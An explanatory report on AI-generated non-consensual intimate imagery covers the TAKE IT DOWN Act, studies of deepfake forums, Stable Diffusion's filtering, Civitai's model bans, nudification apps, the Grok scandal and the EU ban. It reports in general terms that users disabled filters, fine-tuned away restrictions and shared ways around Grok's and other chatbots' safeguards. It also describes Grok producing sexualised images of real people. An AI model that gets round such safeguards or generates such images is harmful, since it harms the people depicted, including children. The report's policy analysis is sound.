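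### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, after taking up the case of a Texas teenager. A classmate had made fake nudes of her, and her family had spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. The Senate passed the bill in February 2025, the House followed on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, whether real or synthetic, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. A synthetic image counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, which may exclude crude fakes.

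Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts to give victims a way to request removal, take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This reverses the earlier default, under which a site could usually leave an image up unless its own rules, a card network's rules or a copyright claim gave it a reason to act.

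Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the platform duties, and Medeiros and colleagues warn that it may enforce them selectively. Civil-liberties groups have also objected that 48 hours leaves little time to check a removal request and that the Act has no penalty for false requests. Platforms may therefore remove lawful pictures too, to avoid trouble.

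The Reddit forum influenced this law only fairly remotely. Campaigners had wanted a federal law on intimate images before deepfakes existed. By 2023, 48 states had some law on the subject, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass one. AI made the cause more urgent, but the cases that prompted Congress to act mostly involved schoolchildren and newer tools, and many of the people responsible may never have heard of the 2017 forum. Without the forum, Congress would probably still have passed a similar law once image generators made such pictures easy to produce.

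Many of the people who make these images know about the Act. In October 2025 a 4chan user asked whether anyone had been arrested under it. Another said no, and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. The exchange shows only what users believed about enforcement. Another user shared images in private groups because "that isn't technically covered in the law". That user may be wrong, since the criminal ban is not limited to public websites.

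The Act punishes people who publish an image and regulates the platforms that host it, but users were right that it does not directly cover people who request one, teach others how to make one or supply the tools. The European Union has chosen to act against the tools as well.

### Activity after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes shut down around 5 May 2025, a week after the House vote. Its notice said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. It is unknown whether the vote prompted this, but the people who ran the site had already shown signs of worrying about legislation. In February 2024 a staff member told the forum that a ban would let him "finally do something else" with his life. That April, days after the British government announced plans to criminalise making such images, the site blocked visitors from Britain.

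Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, from three other sites: 4chan and two large pornography forums that they call Website A and Website B. The 4chan posts came from a board where people request sexual material. They read a sample of 1,000 posts that started threads there, and 86 per cent asked for synthetic sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals such as girlfriends, classmates and colleagues.

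A simple comparison of posts before and after the vote could mislead, because a whole site may be growing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the events. They built it from other pornographic genres on the same site, which neither the Act nor the closure should have affected much. Each genre gets a weight, and the weights add up to one. The researchers choose the weights so that the combination follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote. Afterwards,

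expected posts = w₁ × posts in genre 1 + w₂ × posts in genre 2 + …

estimated effect = actual posts − expected posts

Suppose two genres each get a weight of one half and have 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a given week. The expected number for the deepfake section is then 1,500. If the section has 2,200 posts, the estimated effect is 700 posts.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other genres, as if the events had targeted that genre. They then compared each prediction's error after the vote with its error before. If the error grew most for deepfakes among the 27 genres, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

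| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
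| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The gap in posts was equal to about half of an average week's posts in the study on Website A, a third on 4chan and a tenth in Website B's "AI-generated" category. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe activity on all three sites as at or above the expected level. That slightly overstates the result, because posts labelled "Celebrities" on Website B fell below the expected level, though chance could explain the shortfall. Users of that site choose their own labels, so some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" for the same kind of picture.

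The 4chan result is less certain than its size suggests. With only ten categories to compare, the test could not produce a p-value below 0.100. The whole site was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so the result may only reflect the requests board recovering faster than the others.

The closure of MrDeepFakes may have added to the rise in posts on Website A, but it cannot have started it, because posts began to exceed the expected level in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which set a deadline of 16 March for websites. When they reran the analysis with that date, the average gap between actual and expected posts was similar, at 763 a week.

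Better AI tools could also explain part of the increase on all three sites. If image generators improved during 2025, people would have posted more synthetic images even without a vote or a closure. Posts in older genres would not have changed in the same way, so a synthetic control built from those genres cannot rule out this explanation.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also did not follow individual users from one site to another, so they inferred displacement from the totals. The totals look too large for displacement alone. MrDeepFakes gained an average of about 150 videos a week between its launch and late 2023, whereas Website A alone had 737 more posts a week than expected. The comparison is rough, because a post may contain only a few pictures and MrDeepFakes was busier in its later years, but it suggests that much of the increase came from new activity. The study is therefore good evidence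 that the vote and the closure produced no visible decline on these sites, but weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepFakes.

The study cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure, because they happened a week apart and the data are weekly. The two may also have had opposite effects, so the Act could have deterred some people even though activity rose. For example, if the prospect of prosecution had cut posting on Website A by 200 a week and the closure had added 937, the result would be the same gap of 737. If the vote caused the service provider to abandon MrDeepFakes, the closure was also an effect of the Act.

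Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also measured the response to a law that was about to pass, before the authorities were enforcing it. Their data end four months after the President signed the Act and almost eight months before platforms had to remove images on request. Medeiros and colleagues' data end in November 2025, also before that deadline, so neither study can show what the FTC's powers have achieved since May 2026.

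Enforcement will probably affect the three sites differently. Website A appears to ignore removal requests and uses companies in Belize, so the FTC may struggle to reach it. Website B already seems to comply with many requests. 4chan is based in the United States and accepts removal requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before a victim could find and report them.

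## Sexual content and the release of open image and video generators

Members of the Reddit forum had to write and improve their own software. In 2022 companies began releasing image generators that could draw almost anything from a short written description, called a prompt. People who wanted sexual images of real or invented people could now start from a company's model, so what they could make depended partly on how the company had trained and released it.

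Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. Developers can filter sexual pictures out of the training data, because a model trained on few of them is bad at drawing them. They can also check prompts and finished pictures, but only while the model runs on computers they control. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and remove the checks that came with it.

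### Two releases in 2022

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as an online service. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI removed sexual pictures from the training data, blocked prompts containing explicit words or celebrities' names, checked the finished pictures and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on a large scale.

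Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August with open weights. It had trained the model, with little filtering, on LAION-5B, a public index of web images. The index included pornography, and in December 2023 a researcher found it also included images of child sexual abuse. Stability AI supplied a licence and a filter that blocked sexual images, but nobody could enforce the licence on private computers, and users could easily switch off the filter.

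At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made pictures of celebrities, whom the model could already depict. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let users train a model to depict a specific person from three to five photographs, which made classmates and colleagues possible targets too. Other programmers soon made simpler interfaces and versions trained on more pornography.

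The contrast suggests that OpenAI's choices prevented a good deal of abuse, but the models differed in their training data, their filters and whether users could alter them, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Once Stable Diffusion was free to download, people who wanted sexual images also had little reason to struggle with DALL-E 2, and some might have tried harder if they had had no alternative. Outsiders could not see what DALL-E 2's users made, so a lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that there was little abuse. Keeping a model closed also doesn't guarantee much by itself. In late 2025, as Kamachee and colleagues note, users of xAI's closed model Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

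### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI's next release, Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, allows a closer comparison because the company again made the weights public but changed the training data. It used a classifier from LAION, the group behind the index, to remove sexual pictures before training.

Stability AI chose to remove the pornography. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users on Discord that the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster (Fortune, 2022). A diffusion model can combine things it learned from separate pictures, so one that has learned to draw both children and pornography may be able to draw child abuse even if no such image was in its training data.

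Users complained about several changes, including the loss of sexual content, which some called censorship. The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community that made sexual images, who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the model themselves by training it further on a small set of sexual pictures. He added that none of his critics had explained why a model should include both sexual content and children.

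Others complained that the model no longer imitated particular artists or drew celebrities well. Some blamed the filter, and Creative Bloq quotes a user who believed Stability AI had removed most of the high-quality images. Mostaque said the company had not filtered out artists. It had replaced the text encoder, which turns the words of a prompt into numbers, and the new one responded differently to names.

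The remaining complaint was that 2.0 drew even clothed people badly. The filter did cause this, because its classifier had mistaken many ordinary photographs of people for sexual ones. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning developers, described the result as poorer pictures of humans in general.

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, about two weeks after 2.0. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the first filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The company said it "listened to our users" and made the filter less aggressive, but the filter still removed adult content.

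Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, shows the size of the change. The classifier gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the developer removes everything above a chosen limit. Stability AI set the limit at 0.1 for version 2.0. To make 2.1, it trained the model for 55,000 more steps with the same limit and then for another 155,000 with a limit of 0.98. If a photograph of swimmers scored 0.3, for instance, the filter would have removed it for 2.0 but kept it for the later training of 2.1. A limit of 0.98 removes only pictures that the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe, so some sexual ones probably got through as well.

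Stability AI's explanation for the looser filter in version 2.1 concerns the quality of people, anatomy and hands, and does not mention demand for nudes. The company may have had reasons not to mention it, but the people who wanted sexual images got little from version 2.1. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, the most popular site for sharing altered versions of image models, using three sexual search terms. They found only 128 results for versions 2.0 and 2.1 together, compared with more than 179,000 for the first generation. Complaints about quality therefore explain the looser filter better than demand for sexual images does.

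Kamachee and colleagues also counted the altered models themselves, and gave the ratio of sexual models to others for each generation. Dividing one figure by the other gives approximate totals for the rest:

| Generation | Filtering of training data | Models tagged as sexual | Other models | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (August 2022) | Little | 37,075 | about 76,000 | 33% |
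| Stable Diffusion 2.x (November 2022) | Strict, then looser | 186 | about 900 | 17% |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | about 28,000 | 41% |

They treat these figures as evidence that filtering reduces sexual use, and the lower share for 2.x supports that claim. But the number of non-sexual models also fell by almost 99 per cent, so most of the drop in sexual models occurred because few people used 2.x for anything.

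SDXL provides less support than it seems to for the claim that training data determines use. Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI went back to training on sexual pictures after the backlash, but the company's technical report doesn't discuss this. They infer it partly from how much sexual content people made with SDXL, so that amount is not independent evidence for the claim.

Users of sexual content may have had a larger effect by staying with version 1. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not produce sexual content. Arthur's model of increasing returns fits quite well here. Add-ons made for one generation generally do not work with another, so a generation is worth more to each user when more people make add-ons for it. If the makers of a third of the add-ons had a shared reason to stay with version 1, other users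 had a reason to stay as well. But 2.0 had also lost artists' styles and good pictures of people, which might have been enough to keep the same users on version 1, and nobody has separated these causes.

The preference for version 1 lasted, whatever its cause. In early 2025, people were still downloading the base model of Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. In November 2026, Civitai's training tool still supported it.

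### Models of particular people

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter in a model, which takes a powerful computer. Most people who teach an image generator a face use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It leaves each of the model's large tables of numbers, W, unchanged and adds the product of two small ones:

adapted table = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The result is a small file that other people can download and add to their own copy of the model.

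Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many such files depict real people. They first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had labelled "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads per model. Uploaders applied the label loosely, in one case to a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one.

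They also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight generator, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were made to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. The 96 per cent figure applies only to those 2,083 models, but women were also the subjects of 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in the larger set of 34,439.

It is harder to tell how many of the models were for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". They had reason to be discreet, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people. It did not clearly ban models that could make such pictures, as long as the sample images were clean. Hawkins and colleagues think many uploaders used this gap, which is plausible. They counted models, however, and one download might lead to no sexual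 images or thousands.

Estimates of sexual use in general also depend on what is measured. Kamachee and colleagues found sexual tags on a third of Civitai's models for the first Stable Diffusion generation, whereas Hawkins and colleagues found titles that advertised sexual content on 3.3 per cent of the Stable Diffusion models they took from Civitai. Titles probably understate sexual use, since people may avoid explicit ones. Tags may overstate it, because a general-purpose model may be tagged as sexual just because it can also draw nudes. Even the lower figure would mean that sexual use was common from early on, though not that it was the main use.

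The deepfake makers also moved quickly to better models. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and in December, 44 per cent of the new Flux LoRA files in the sample were made to depict real individuals. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models totalled only about $1,500 in Civitai's virtual currency, so most of the makers, like the tutors on MrDeepFakes, were working for something other than money.

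### Counting sexual videos

By 2025 video generators had become good enough for the same thing to happen again. Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight models people used for sexual videos. They chose ten model families that had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, then looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups. Most of these had no data they could count, which left six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, along with Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models.

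On Reddit they searched for each model's name and recorded the number of results. On Civitai they searched with the adult-content filter off and then on, and subtracted to get the number of sexual models. For each model they compared its share of the sexual results with its share of the others. A ratio above 1 means that the model turns up disproportionately in sexual content. The results for Wan 2.x, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

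| Search | Share of non-sexual results | Share of sexual results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 16% | 40% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41% | 62% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 91% | 94% | 1.04 |

Wan was clearly important, but the last row shows that it dominated Civitai's videos of every kind, and people used it for sexual ones only slightly more than its general popularity would predict. On Reddit, Stability AI's video model had an even larger share of the sexual results, at 46 per cent. Search results are a rough measure, since a post complaining about a model counts as much as one showing off a video made with it.

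Kamachee and colleagues assume that people use the same models for NCII as for other sexual videos, because looking for NCII directly would have raised legal and ethical problems. The assumption would mislead if one model were mainly popular for sexual cartoons and another for realistic people. They looked for such a difference among the ten models and did not see one. The method is therefore reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't measure how much of the sexual video online is abusive.

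Reports of child sexual abuse material involving generative AI have risen steeply over the same years. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, received 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The total includes other things, such as AI-written guides to grooming, and it depends on how hard companies look. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in January 2026 that the number of realistic AI-made abuse videos it found had risen by 26,362 per cent in a year, to about 265 times the very small number it found in 2024. These figures show a serious and growing problem, but not which generators people used.

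### Developers' responsibility

Kamachee and colleagues argue that companies' choices predictably shape this misuse. In their view, if a developer trains a realistic video model without effective filtering, adds no later safeguards and releases the weights, it foreseeably contributes to harm that it could have reduced. They make the same argument about sites that host models designed for NCII. They claim that filtering makes abuse take more time and skill, and that many offenders are teenagers with little of either. They accept that filtering can't make abuse impossible, since people can always teach a model what was filtered out.

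Unfiltered models are already available and nobody can recall them. Kamachee and colleagues call the objection based on this fact the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and respond by comparing NCII with online piracy. Pirated films never disappeared, but research they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They also point out that early choices have lasting effects. LAION's index was public for more than two years before its makers removed the abuse images that the researcher had found, and by then developers had trained many models on it.

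The reply has some force for older kinds of image, because one company's filter achieves little if an equally good unfiltered model is easy to get. It has less force for each new generation of models. Deepfake makers adopted Flux because it was better than the models they had, so a filter in the best open model could deny them the improvement, at least until someone releases an equally good unfiltered one.

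The evidence that filtering works is weaker for video than for images. Alibaba says it filtered sexual content from all of Wan's training data, but Wan still became a leading model for sexual videos. The filter may have been weak, but Alibaba did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. The makers of Mochi 1 reported no safeguards, yet the model's share of sexual results was only a twentieth of its share of other results. People may choose whichever model makes the best videos. Few developers publish enough to settle the question. None of the ten reported training the finished model to resist sexual requests or releasing it in stages.

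Methods for removing a trained model's ability to generate sexual content are not yet reliable. Most fail when someone fine-tunes the model again, although a few newer ones have lasted longer in tests.

Advocates of open models make the broader argument that open weights keep a few companies from controlling the technology and let outside researchers study its safety. Kamachee and colleagues partly accept this argument, so their study recommends safeguards rather than a ban on releasing weights. One of the study's contributors, Stella Biderman, works at EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models.

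Filters also raise a free expression objection. A model needs almost the same abilities to draw a consenting or invented adult as to draw someone who never agreed, so a filter strict enough to hinder abuse also hinders lawful uses. Mostaque answered that adults could fine-tune the model themselves, but this does not fully resolve the objection, because abusers can do the same. Stable Diffusion 2.0 also showed that a badly set filter can spoil non-sexual images, though that is mostly an argument for better classifiers.

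In April 2025, Arkansas passed a law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

### Civitai and the card processors

Payment companies pressured the toolmakers before most legislators did. Civitai launched in November 2022, and by April 2024 it was receiving 23.2 million visits a month, according to LA Weekly. Users could share models on the site and pay to generate images there, using a virtual currency called Buzz. For a time Civitai encouraged models of real people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer Buzz for a model they wanted, and found at least one request for a model of a private person with almost no public presence online.

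Civitai had already changed its rules once under pressure from a supplier. 404 Media revealed that executives at OctoML, the company that generated the site's images, thought some of those images "could be categorized as child pornography". The two companies then introduced new measures against abuse.

The dispute over payments began in January 2025. Civitai (2025) says payment processors told it to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai does not name the processors, and they have not given their side, but Civitai's later actions fit its account. It first offered less than they had asked for, banning depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped people earning money from the likenesses of real people and made content depicting them harder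 to find.

The new restrictions were not enough to keep Civitai's card processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that the processor was leaving and blamed a policy of treating AI sites with sexual content as high-risk even when the content is legal. It said it could not reverse the restrictions because specialist processors would not begin talks without them. The processor left a day early, on 22 May.

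The next day Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment processors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law four days earlier, but it does not cover the models, so the ban went further than American federal law required. Pressure from payment processors and months of critical reporting by 404 Media probably explain most of why it did.

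Users organised to save the banned models and soon put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited nonconsensual sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The number on Hugging Face was about a seventh of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban seems to have made these models harder to find, although nobody knows how many people kept private copies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another large site, Tensor.Art, also restricted sexual and celebrity models because of payment processors.

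Civitai spent the summer of 2025 trying to replace card payments with gift cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October, Civitai began taking cards again, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content. It also stopped letting people use free Buzz, which they earned by taking part in the community, for sexual images, partly because payment processors required it. Civitai said it would build a network that no payment company or government could shut down.

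Civitai made its larger concession in April 2026, when it removed sexual content from its original address, civitai.com, and moved it to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's page, says that the new site takes only cryptocurrency. Civitai.com now has the default that the processors wanted, and people who want sexual images have to go to another address and probably pay in a less convenient way. Much of this material is lawful, so the change also burdens people who never made an image of anyone real.

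The two sites still ran side by side in November 2026 (Releasebot, *Civitai Release Notes*, 2026). They share models, but a creator can give a model a different title and cover on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for sexual content. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often used for abusive models and got more than 29,000 results, mostly from Civitai. Some of the terms are ordinary words, so many of those models may be harmless.

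Some developers now forbid sexual use in their licences, and since October 2026 civitai.red has labelled their models "SFW only" (safe for work). Such terms still do little to restrain people who run a model at home, but many people now generate images on Civitai's computers, where the company can enforce them.

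## Undressing apps, Grok and the European ban

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. They let people make fake nudes of someone they know without running an image model at home, which many would struggle to do. Users often need only an email address to register, and the first few pictures are free (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

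Undressing apps were a disreputable business with a large audience for several years. In the winter of 2025–26, the chatbot Grok gave users of the social network X a similar tool. Within a year, a European Union ban covering both was in force.

### Audiences and revenues

One of the first apps, DeepNude, appeared in 2019. Its developer had trained it only on pictures of women, so it could not undress men. It had more than 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. The services advertised on mainstream social networks and rewarded customers for referring new ones, much as adult websites had paid for referrals in the 1990s. Other services ran on the messaging app Telegram through automated accounts called bots, which turned photographs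 sent by users into nudes. WIRED found at least 50 such bots in October 2024, with a combined 4 million monthly users by Telegram's counts.

Estimates of revenue vary with what they include. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited 85 nudification websites and put the business at about $36 million. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman or put her in a bikini. The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Those totals cover all uses of the apps, so they greatly overstate demand for fake nudes if many of the apps are general photo editors.

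A Dutch study by Offlimits (2025) found no apps specifically for making nudes in either app store, but a Google search quickly led to sites that reviewed and promoted nudification websites. The stores had apparently kept out apps that advertised undressing, but not all those that could do it. Legislators later had to decide whether to ban only apps that advertised undressing or also others that could do it.

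### South Korea's Telegram rooms

In May 2024, South Korean media reported on networks of Telegram chat rooms whose members made and shared sexual images of women and girls. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes how members from the same school or other institution gathered material on their peers. The victims included pupils and teachers at more than 500 schools. In September, 6,000 people protested in Seoul to demand punishment for those who viewed the images as well as those who made them. Later that month, parliament made it a crime to possess or watch such images.

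Chat rooms of this kind existed before the apps. In 2019, journalists and police uncovered the "Nth rooms", Telegram groups whose members extorted sexual images from vulnerable women. Cha and colleagues trace similar abuse back to the computer networks of the 1990s. AI removed the need to film or threaten anyone, because a picture from social media was enough.

South Korea had already made it a crime in 2020 to produce sexual deepfakes for distribution. The law did not prevent the scandal, though it may have deterred some people. The scale of the abuse is also uncertain. *Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 report that counted nearly 90 schools and 600 students worldwide. That is far fewer schools than the South Korean figure alone, probably because the two counts required different evidence that a school was affected.

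### Grok on X

Grok's maker, xAI, which also owns X, was more permissive than its main rivals. In August 2025 it gave its image and video generator a "spicy" setting that allowed nudity. In late December, X added a button that let users have Grok alter a picture someone else had posted, without that person's permission. Users could also reply to a photograph and tell Grok what to change.

Thousands of users began asking Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the people in the pictures were children. Grok published the pictures in replies on X, where the women and their followers could see them, whereas a nudification website sends the picture privately to the customer, who has to post it elsewhere to share it.

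Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, examined everything Grok's account posted publicly over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026 and counted about 6,700 sexualised or undressed images an hour. Bloomberg, which published her figure, reported an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading websites for such images. The comparison exaggerates Grok's share of the activity, because nudification services do not publish most of what their customers make, but it shows how much more of the abuse was now public.

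The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. About 65 per cent of the sample was sexualised, so

estimated sexualised images = 0.65 × 4.6 million = about 3 million.

The sample is large enough that chance would change the total by only about 30,000 either way, so the definition matters much more. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear and did not examine the requests, so it could not tell how many pictures showed real people who had not agreed. Its estimate that 23,000 images appeared to show children is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. The New York Times used a narrower definition, sexualised images of women, and estimated that there were 1.8 million among 4.4 million images over nine days, or about 8,000 an hour.

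X restricted Grok in stages:

1. On 9 January it limited requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Journalists found that free users could still edit pictures on Grok's website, in its app and elsewhere on X.
2. On 14 January it said Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal.
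3. A day later, users across Europe could reportedly still make pictures of real people in bikinis, according to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks.

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, objected that people had misused many other apps in the same way. WIRED had indeed found people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis, but neither OpenAI nor Google ran a social network that published the results automatically. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* recounts that X also blamed its users for what they had asked Grok to do. Users made the requests, but X had added the button and decided what Grok would refuse.

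Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January and restored it within about three weeks, after X promised more safeguards. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create. X had announced its main restrictions before any of these investigations reached a decision, so publicity and the threat of being blocked probably mattered more than fines. App stores may also have had an influence, as NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes.

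There is no good evidence that customers of nudification apps led xAI to design Grok as it did. The apps had shown that many people wanted nudified pictures, but Grok's "spicy" setting suggests that xAI wanted to attract users of sexual content in general. Requests for nudified pictures spread once a mainstream product made them easy, and 404 Media found a Telegram channel with thousands of members who shared ways around Grok's safeguards.

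### How the ban entered the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 banned several uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, but not nudification. It only required people to disclose that a deepfake was artificial, which does little to help someone whose fake nude is circulating. A separate directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such images a crime.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its requirements. The proposal contained no ban on nudification. After the Grok scandal began, about 50 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) called for one, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Nudification blocks*. The Omnibus was already before Parliament, and Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led work on it, told Euronews (2026) that they saw it as an opportunity to close a gap in the law.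 Member states added a ban to their version in March. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May and adopted it on 8 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply.

Europe might well have banned nudification apps without Grok. On 18 December 2025, before the scandal, Britain's government announced plans for a ban. But the EU had gone more than six years without banning the apps, and agreed on a ban about four months after the scandal. The Grok scandal probably explains that speed. It may also explain why the ban covers general-purpose products, since a ban aimed only at specialist apps would not have applied to Grok.

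### What the law prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. For the company that supplies an AI system, the test has up to three steps:

1. If the purpose of the system is to make such material, the company may not offer it in the EU.
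2. If it has another purpose, the next question is whether users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without "significant technical modification". If they cannot, the system is legal.
3. If they can, the company may offer the system only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this, and it must also correct misuse that people report.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and cover the particular image, so a woman who once posed for a nude photograph has not thereby agreed to a fake one. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a system for making intimate images must have a way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the uploader claims to have permission probably does not meet that standard.

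Realism depends on how the person looks, not on whether the scene could happen. The ban covers a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon, for example, but not a cartoon of her. Users may change the background of an existing nude, as long as they do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity.

The regulation leaves out many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal. Its recitals exclude partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so the ban does not cover an ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she never consented. The ban would still cover some of Grok's pictures, because the definition includes exposed buttocks.

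The ban on using such systems is also narrow. It applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager at home uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph, the Act therefore covers the company that supplied the app, but the teenager's conduct is left to criminal law.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including removing sexual pictures from training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and suspending abusive accounts. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That is more lenient than the regulation's main text, which requires safeguards to prevent it "reliably". Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but that users can get round the blocks.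 Even these companies might be breaking the law under the main text, though they probably comply under the recitals if they fix reported weaknesses.

"Significant technical modification" is also undefined. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic pictures would surely qualify. It is less clear whether adding a small ready-made file that someone else has trained, which takes a few minutes, would qualify. The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Its existing guidelines on the AI Act's other bans are not binding, and it leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

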